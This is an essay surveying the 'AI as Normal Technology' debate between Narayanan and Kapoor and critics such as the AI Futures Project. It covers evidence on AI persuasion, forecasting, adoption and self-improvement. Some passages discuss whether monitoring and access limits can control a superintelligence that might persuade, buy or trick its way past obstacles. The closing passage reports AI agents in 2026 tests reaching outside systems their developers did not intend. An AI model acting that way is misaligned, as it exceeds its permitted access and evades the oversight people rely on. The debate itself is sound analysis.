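They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject every measure with some of these features. They write that voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders more time, and that American limits on exporting AI chips are modest. They worry about licences for new models and bans on models that anyone can download, because they expect governments to keep demanding more such powers as AI improves.

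"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restriction partly on practical grounds. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI requires nothing as scarce. The paper estimates that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. In its view, people made the internet safer without restricting access to computers, by paying researchers to report security flaws and by improving browsers and operating systems. It recommends similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, it proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

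The slow diffusion the authors describe is a problem for this plan. If hospitals take years to adopt a useful tool, they will probably take years to adopt a defensive one, and a restriction that gains only a few months could then be valuable. The authors partly concede this, saying that limiting access might help in the short run and that the change won't be smooth by default. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. They expect that governments that don't improve will be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

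### What "normal" does not mean

The paper compares AI to electricity, but readers have often taken its title to mean that AI is unimportant. By their own account, the authors' expectations for AI's effect on labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. They considered "AI as Technology" a better title in principle, but thought it wouldn't convey their disagreement with people who see AI as an exception to history. "Normal" also doesn't mean predictable. They say that the delusions some people develop with chatbots surprised most observers, whereas the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by 2025.

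The thesis doesn't depend on AI progress stopping either. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Its authors found this strange, because they had argued that AI's effects would be gradual even if its capabilities kept improving quickly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would therefore be evidence for or against their view.

The essay gives little support to opponents of regulation. Its authors want rules for AI in dangerous settings, and in 2026 they listed transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that they and people more alarmed about AI agree on. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, adds that the essay's argument against drastic measures doesn't apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and damage to the environment.

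In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor mostly applied the framework to particular fields and did not revise it. Their essays included one in February on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper, and one in June on why it hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't". In May, they and colleagues criticised the evidence missing from Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system for $916, but accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

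In a footnote to the 2025 guide, the authors acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. Even then, they don't expect superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They are still watching for repeated self-improvement, and in August 2026 they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

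## What have critics on each side said against the normal technology thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor give little space to the idea that AI could soon improve itself repeatedly, but their best-known critics think almost everything depends on it. In the summer of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a long reply to their essay. The project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be out of date. The group therefore considers the rest of its writing its strongest answer, but it also argues against six specific claims.

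Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in their AI as Normal Technology guide. They attributed the reply to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and accepted that it was in good faith. They declined to answer it point by point because they thought he had misidentified the disagreement between the two sides. As a result, they answered some of his objections directly, but readers have to look at their other writing for responses to others.

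### Doctors who don't wait for their hospitals

Alexander and his colleagues first dispute the claim that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to sepsis warnings and criminal risk scores. Alexander and his colleagues consider these examples outdated, because in the 2010s a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a software company and train its staff before anyone could use such a tool, whereas a doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anybody. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander says this feels right, and that he and many fellow doctors type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. They also cite lawyers, whose use of AI reportedly rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

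Alexander's group thinks the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. Two days before they started writing, Grok, the chatbot built into X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, and afterward millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys define AI use too broadly. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its figure includes software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking for a second opinion is sensible because even an unreliable tool can catch errors, and they expect malpractice law and professional codes to stop doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

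The gap between 76% and 12% is too large for the two surveys to be measuring the same habit. But better numbers wouldn't settle the argument, because the two sides are asking different questions. Alexander asks whether people can use AI for serious work without their institution's approval, which they clearly can, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether those people let the AI decide, which most of them apparently don't.

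How much slow adoption matters also depends on what one is trying to predict. Suppose 1,000 companies could let an AI run their computer networks, but only ten do it immediately and the other 990 wait twenty years. The economy would barely change at first, because only 1% of the companies are using the AI. But if such an AI can do enormous damage when it goes wrong, ten companies may be enough to cause it. Alexander's group cares most about three early users: the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. It notes that the US Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their essay, so the two sides have barely debated it.

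The AI as Normal Technology guide explains why AI seems to be spreading so fast. When its authors first heard about the internet in the 1990s, expensive computers and slow dial-up gave them years to get used to the idea. New AI abilities now reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias, but now say they were wrong.

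### Learning to drive

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the danger of letting a car learn from its mistakes on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any limit on the speed of learning must allow for much faster progress. The group thinks the difference is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example, and sees no reason why AI should always be worse at this than people. A more efficient AI might learn a lot about society just from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

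One reader, who agreed with the reply overall, had taught adults to ride motorcycles and doubted the example. To turn left, a rider briefly pushes the handlebars to the right. Learners do this without an explanation, and often don't believe it when told. Evolution may have already given them most of the skill, in which case ten hours of lessons doesn't measure how fast anyone can learn from nothing.

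Data efficiency also can't remove every delay. An AI that learned more from each patient might need 200 people to test a drug instead of 2,000, but finding out how many are alive after five years would still take five years.

Research on AI itself has fewer delays of this kind, which is why self-improvement is so important to Alexander's group. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of this research gradually, without a single moment when it takes off. The AI Futures Project agrees that there won't be such a moment, because it forecasts very fast growth without jumps. Alexander and his colleagues compare this growth to the slope of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which "you still wouldn't want to ski down." A quantity that doubles every month, for example, becomes 4,096 times as large in a year without ever jumping.

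Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider self-improvement a crux, since they think the main obstacles to AI's power lie outside the AI. They had already argued in May 2025, in "AGI is not a milestone", that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) But Alexander's group argued that AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models, so self-improvement could happen inside them without waiting for anyone else. The resulting superintelligence could then help the companies with the remaining obstacles, for example by getting officials to cut red tape. Both sides accept that the obstacles exist, but they disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could persuade, buy or trick its way past them. This makes self-improvement more of a crux than Narayanan and Kapoor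 allow.

### Mozart and the tree shrew

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project responds with a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the same kind of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, the AI Futures Project argues, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. If only tree shrews had ever existed and Mozart was due in a few years, his intelligence would be worth discussing.

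This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's more important claim, that intelligence isn't the same as power. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay also posted on the forum LessWrong, the blogger oliviahelens replies that the most powerful people usually aren't the cleverest, but they can hire the cleverest, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs.

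The same essay disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that no useful sense of "intelligence" makes AI more intelligent than people using AI. According to oliviahelens, this is true only by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for about twenty years that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. The blogger thinks the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but consider it a special case.

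The sharpest misunderstanding was over the prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events. Alexander's group agrees that some events are unpredictable for anyone, but sees no reason the limit should be the level of today's best humans. In 1980, the limit would have seemed to be the level of professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found "superforecasters" who did better, and later, websites combined many people's forecasts in ways that did better still. They add that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to make humans perfect forecasters.

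This exasperated Narayanan and Kapoor, who had spent a whole section of their essay arguing that biology doesn't set the limit of human ability. They asked whether Alexander thought they believed a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections. They argue that people keep getting better at forecasting thanks to better polls, training and tools, and that this history supports their view.

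They are right that he misread them, but their clarification makes the prediction harder to test. They had compared AI with teams of people who use "simple automated tools", and the guide says that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison. If one of the tools is itself an excellent AI forecaster, a team that copies its answers can't lose to it. To test the prediction, someone would have to decide which tools still count as simple.

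The motorcycle teacher also found a weakness in the argument from Alexander's group. The group describes geniuses who overtake earlier geniuses, but only by modest amounts, and Einstein wasn't exponentially smarter than Newton. These examples show that people keep raising the record, but not that anything could far exceed it. The teacher thought a better argument would explain why AI is different, for instance because the number of transistors that fit in a building can grow much further than a brain can.

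### A spam filter or a spy

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with ordinary computer security methods, such as monitoring and limits on access. The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group doesn't expect such methods to work against a superintelligence.

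It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security problems into two kinds. If your enemy isn't the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, a good password will probably protect you. If it is the Mossad, you will die and can do nothing about it. Agencies that face such opponents worry about the loyalty of their own people as well as their passwords. Ordinary computer security can usually skip that step, because nobody has to wonder whether Gmail's spam filter is plotting against them. Alexander's group thinks people will have to wonder this about advanced AI, so it wants AI that doesn't want to harm them in the first place.

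The guide doesn't answer the Mossad comparison directly. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the comparison assumes what they deny, since the Mossad has money, agents and a government behind it, and they would never let an AI collect anything similar. This reply is reasonable as long as every owner of a powerful AI is careful. If one careless owner could cause a disaster, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on society's general resilience, and it is hard to judge how much that would help.

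Kapoor had debated the point in person with Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* writer, on 6 May 2025 at an event held by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected many people to have lasting jobs monitoring AI and checking its work. Lifland thought those jobs would last only until AIs became better than humans at monitoring other AIs. He conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought fast progress much more likely.

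### Risks that nobody can measure

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, like asteroids and unlike nuclear war. The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction is incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter at 40% or more. An unknown fact could settle the question of either nuclear war or misalignment, such as whether China's leader is planning to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will behave like agents with goals of their own.

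The essay by oliviahelens accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but puts AI on the other side. An asteroid follows a single path that astronomers can measure, while the outcome of AI will depend on billions of decisions that people haven't made yet, which makes it much more like nuclear war.

Alexander's group also thinks the distinction is dangerous. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about Covid. The "growthers" saw a virus spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" believed that most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, and that very bad outcomes were unlikely. The base-raters were wrong, and the AI Futures Project worries that governments will make the same mistake with AI by taking uncertainty about the danger as proof of safety. Its writers concede that this is a single hand-picked example, and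 that the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet came to nothing.

This objection makes Narayanan and Kapoor sound more complacent than they are. They oppose expensive policy based on invented probabilities, but not research or preparation. In the subtitle of a July 2024 essay, they complain of speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, those estimates would imply 9.6 million and 1.6 billion expected deaths. This gap supports their complaint up to a point, because estimates that vary this much are a poor guide to how much a government should give up to reduce the risk. But even the lower figure would justify a lot of effort, so uncertainty about the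 number is no reason to do little.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the standard inconsistently. They worry that AI will erode trust in society, but as their critics point out, nobody has a precise model of that risk either.

Alexander's last objection concerns distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe what might follow the world of their essay. They say this would be as futile as trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They give no dates, so the AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they mean 50 to 100 years. The group expects AI to transform the world much sooner, but it argues that people should prepare even for problems their children will face. People today wish that earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations, borrowed less and been more careful with antibiotics.

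These examples differ from electricity because people could foresee them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it. So the disagreement is about which kind of problem AI is. Computer scientists have written about machines escaping human control since the middle of the twentieth century, which makes AI look more like antibiotic resistance. But they have been wrong about almost everything about how such machines would work, and precautions they designed in 1960 would probably be useless now.

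### Why is a middle ground so hard to find?

Many people have tried to find a middle position between *AI 2027* and the normal technology thesis. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is surprisingly difficult, because each is a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. Anyone who takes half of each may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about all of it, not just slightly off.

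Someone could believe that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 but that businesses will still take forty years to reorganise around it. They would have to explain why an AI that can outthink every manager in the world can't help businesses reorganise faster. Someone else might expect AI to automate AI research around 2040 and the results to take another fifteen years to spread. That position is consistent, and its dates fall between those of the two groups, but the person holding it still has to decide what makes the results spread. If they think AI will eventually overcome whatever is in the way, they agree with Alexander about causes and only expect everything to happen later.

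Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is therefore more convincing about causes than about dates. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same guide, where they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a person can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could, for example, expect slow economic change and still fear a sudden catastrophe. A middle ground therefore seems possible if people accept some of the arguments and reject others, rather than taking a midpoint between the forecasts.

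The guide doesn't place its view at one end of a spectrum. It says that "only in the Silicon Valley bubble" could anyone mistake that view for a sceptical one, and that readers who want something moderate may already have found it. It describes its claim, that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, as very weak. Readers who share its view of how technology changes society find this almost too obvious to need saying, but people who expect superintelligence also find their own view obvious.

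The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much as it did in 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to offer a scenario, which their questioners consider a gap in the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who believes that technology largely determines what happens next. They mention a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to describe the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has agreed that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

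They have a weaker case for declining all such questions. A person can refuse to describe 2045 in detail and still say what would change her mind before then. The guide partly makes up for this with a plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform some field of work. According to the guide, crossing such a threshold would put their claims under much greater strain.

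Despite these disagreements, the AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", because both sides want AI companies to be more open, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other side in a year, and preferred these to exchanging rebuttals. In the guide, they announced a joint statement on points of agreement, which came out that November.

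### Did accelerationists attack the thesis?

Accelerationists have mostly ignored the normal technology thesis. No leading accelerationist seems to have published a sustained attack on Narayanan and Kapoor, although e/acc's followers argue mainly in short social media posts, where brief attacks are easy to miss.

The most powerful accelerationists criticized doomers rather than the normal technology thesis. After President Trump presented his AI plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for accelerationists and named David Sacks, an investor and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as their leader in Washington. Two weeks later Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main evidence was that five American companies were competing closely and none had pulled away from the rest, though he admitted that this could change (Axios, 2025, *David Sacks'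 "Goldilocks" scenario*). That November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Some of this sounds much like Narayanan and Kapoor. In Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, Sacks says that replacing a whole human job is very hard and replacing pieces of it is easier. Another article by Fortune (2025) reported his view that humans remain in control. He doesn't appear to cite the Princeton essay in any of these remarks, and he didn't need to draw on it. As dkalish observed in 2025, many policymakers in Washington already thought of AI as just another technology that could help American innovation.

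Investors had also reached a similar position on regulation independently. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, three writers from Andreessen's firm, a16z, argue that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone until they understand its risks better. Narayanan and Kapoor also put most of their defences outside the model. But Martin Casado, one of the three a16z writers, had made the investors' case in December 2024, four months before the thesis appeared, in the post *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024).

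Accelerationists would have had trouble adopting the whole thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor want rules for AI in dangerous settings, and they describe American talk of an arms race with China as "shrill", though that race is one of the accelerationists' main reasons for hurrying. If the benefits depend on schools, hospitals and firms slowly learning to use AI, building the strongest model a few months earlier matters much less. Someone who shares Andreessen's hopes could have called the thesis a dreary underestimate of what AI will do. No prominent accelerationist seems to have made that criticism, which suggests that they saw the thesis as harmless, or as useful against their main opponents.

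Official language later moved away from anything like "normal technology". In 2026 Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how accelerationists were losing influence in the White House, where Sacks had left his post. That September, Trump told the United Nations that he now preferred the term "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objected that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both depend on broken metaphors. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about treating AI as a separate species.

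### A critic who might keep the policy

The criticism closest to an accelerationist's comes from oliviahelens, who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate what AI will do while denying that they do so. For oliviahelens, they may be completely right that AI will spread slowly, but that is only evidence about institutions, because a change can take decades and still be unlike anything before it. Oliviahelens argues that AI can use its own mind to act on the world, whereas earlier inventions helped people use theirs. The essay ends by calling AI "miraculous technology", with which humanity could thrive beyond its wildest dreams.

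Unlike e/acc writers, however, oliviahelens makes the good outcome conditional on solving alignment and governing AI well. For oliviahelens, the most concrete danger is a person with a computer designing a deadly pathogen, and the writer accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of not facing how different such a world would be. That is only partly fair, since they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they present screening as one precaution among many and don't discuss whether a world that needed it so badly would still be normal.

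Even oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about policy "may be correct". In this view, resilience and decentralisation could be good ideas because AI is abnormal, since a country can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This resembles Buterin's d/acc, but oliviahelens also wants the United States and the West to keep control over the direction of AI. Buterin wants to discourage a race to beat China, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe in one. All of them can support stronger defences, but they would probably disagree about whom the defences are for.

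### The trouble with "normal"

Some people in the effective altruism movement think the name "normal technology" is wrong. One noted that Narayanan had talked about a future in which CEOs might leave most of their big decisions to AI. This person argued that if Apple's CEO could do that, the AI would be something out of science fiction, and calling it normal would be a "huge misnomer". Another agreed that the word "normal" invites misreading, but pointed out that the CEO might be relying on many narrow tools rather than one artificial mind.

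The political scientist Yascha Mounk put a milder version to Narayanan in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Mounk is skeptical of Silicon Valley's predictions. In 2017, someone who is now very famous there told him that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby green field in eighteen months. But he still thought that a change on the scale of electricity sounds "pretty abnormal". Narayanan replied that people should take AI seriously, and that he and Kapoor wouldn't be spending their careers on it otherwise. That is true, but it doesn't explain why "normal" is the right word for a change of that scale.

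A better defence is that the history of technology was never reassuring. Thompson, who considers the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, lists what has been normal for new technologies: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments had to break up, and years of deadly chaos before safety rules arrived, as in coal mining and meatpacking. Calling AI "normal" in this sense means only that its problems will be of a kind people have dealt with before. Thompson acknowledges that the comparison could fail if AI learns to improve itself, because cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

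The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing the work for Jotwell, also asks how anyone can call generative AI normal, but he likes the label and hopes it will catch on. He thinks that even misreadings of it will be constructive, because it deflates grandiose claims and puts the burden of proof on those who say that the coming decades will be unlike anything in history.

Ohm is right about the burden of proof when the question is what to believe, but people can prepare for a risk without proof that it will happen, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. His own disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about substance rather than the name. He thinks they rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to the few investors and companies that profit from AI, and he finds their later essays tamer than their book *AI Snake Oil*.

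People who want to refuse AI altogether belong to neither camp and have a separate reason to dislike the word "normal". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) treated the word as rhetoric and rejected it. A teacher who wants to keep chatbots out of her classroom could reasonably fear that calling them normal makes their arrival sound settled. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Watters that people can choose what to do with a technology, but they have also written that AI "is not going away".

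## Which of the disputed predictions have held up?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion is not clear-cut, partly because several experiments tested something slightly different from what the two had predicted. According to oliviahelens, events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. If so, their critics were entitled to be blunt.

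### Can AI out-persuade an expert?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

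The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying its methods. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that machines beat people at chess because they are faster, but calls human slowness "irrelevant in most areas". Slowness mattered a great deal in these conversations, which counts against that part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning.

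The prediction was only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest", and people give up nothing by changing their rating of a policy. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up £20 for charity, because people often donate willingly, and the same objection applies to the £1 experiment.

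A closer test would be whether an AI can persuade careful office workers to give up their passwords more often than a skilled con artist can. Researchers can't easily run that experiment with real passwords, so the prediction may go untested for a long time, which is a weakness of the prediction as well as of the research.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections, unless people talk to persuasive AIs every week, but less so about an AI persuading a supervisor to approve something, because the effect only has to last until the supervisor approves it.

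The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of true claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

### Can AI out-forecast an expert?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander, who disagrees with them about most things, calls this prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He concedes that he has thought about it longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation.

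At the time, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's summer forecasting cup. A bot won on 5 September, the first time an AI had won the seasonal contest, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's creator, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

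The cup is a weak test of the prediction. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The questions cover about four months and include the price of oil as well as politics. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournament results were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

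Metaculus ran a better test between January and April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the leading bots into another, then compared the two on 99 questions. The bots lost by an average of 1.25 points, a margin small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier they had lost by 20 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Although the questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, this contest comes closest to the comparison with human teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

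The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing comparison, ForecastBench. Its July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term and mostly reward looking up data.

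AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fails only if it goes on to surpass them. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks there may be little room left for improvement. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film receipts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep matches unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts, while nobody does the same for wars. He estimates a 70% chance that AI will far outperform top human forecasters.

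Even Alexander expects the best possible AI to improve only modestly on prediction markets. He roughly estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, such an AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. That difference would be very valuable to an investor making hundreds of such bets, but most voters wouldn't notice it. Because "meaningfully" is undefined, the two sides could agree on the result and still dispute who was right.

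AI is also weaker at the forecasts governments need most, which concern the effects of a decision. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found it significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

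### How fast is AI spreading?

Of the normal technology thesis's predictions, slow diffusion has held up best so far. In 2025, even among ChatGPT's paying customers, fewer than 7% used its "thinking" models on a given day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

Businesses are adopting AI steadily. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. Adoption could speed up, but the figures also count firms that use AI only a little, so they probably overstate the change.

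*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software should be an easy case for rapid change, because programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their products instantly. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026). People still have to decide what is worth building and find others who want it. This is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

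The AI companies' income fits the "normal technology" view less well. According to a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, apparently by one of *AI 2027*'s writers, the leading companies' revenue has exceeded even what that scenario predicted. Customers are evidently willing to pay before the benefits show up in their accounts. And two years of slow change can't establish a claim about decades, because a ten-year process and a forty-year one might start in much the same way.

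### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Narayanan (2026) made the thesis's main condition explicit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that July. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and added that he wasn't especially worried about AI that improves itself.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's measurements. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems that May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and no outsider has checked them. But the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

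These findings are compatible. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and an AI instantly does work that would have taken 25 of them. The project still takes 75 days, so research is only a third faster. To double the pace, the AI would have to save 50 days, including time that people spend waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

Going from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is fast, but still gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor expected growth without a sudden jump, as did the AI Futures Project, so the absence of one doesn't favour either side. Evidence on whether the pace of progress doubles, and then doubles again, would favour one of them.

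### Has defence kept up?

D/acc is harder to test because it is mainly advice about what to build. But it rests on the factual claim that defenders can stay ahead if people help them. Buterin was most confident about this claim in computer security.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On its tests, AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own was improving faster than the earlier trend. This doesn't by itself count against d/acc, because the skill of finding a flaw is just as useful to someone repairing it. Buterin's claim depends on how many hospitals and water companies have installed the repairs, which the tests don't measure.

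Developers have started giving defenders a head start. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. This favours defence over attack, as d/acc recommends, though the company decides who counts as a defender. Nobody seems to have published a count of the serious flaws fixed through such programmes before attackers could use them, so it is hard to say whether defenders or attackers are ahead.

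During tests in 2026, AI agents also gained access to outside systems without their developers intending it. This weakens Buterin's case somewhat, since those systems' defences failed. It weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case more, since they had written that keeping control of AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They could answer that the developers neglected ordinary precautions, such as limits on access. But if some of the world's most experienced companies get those precautions wrong, applying them is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

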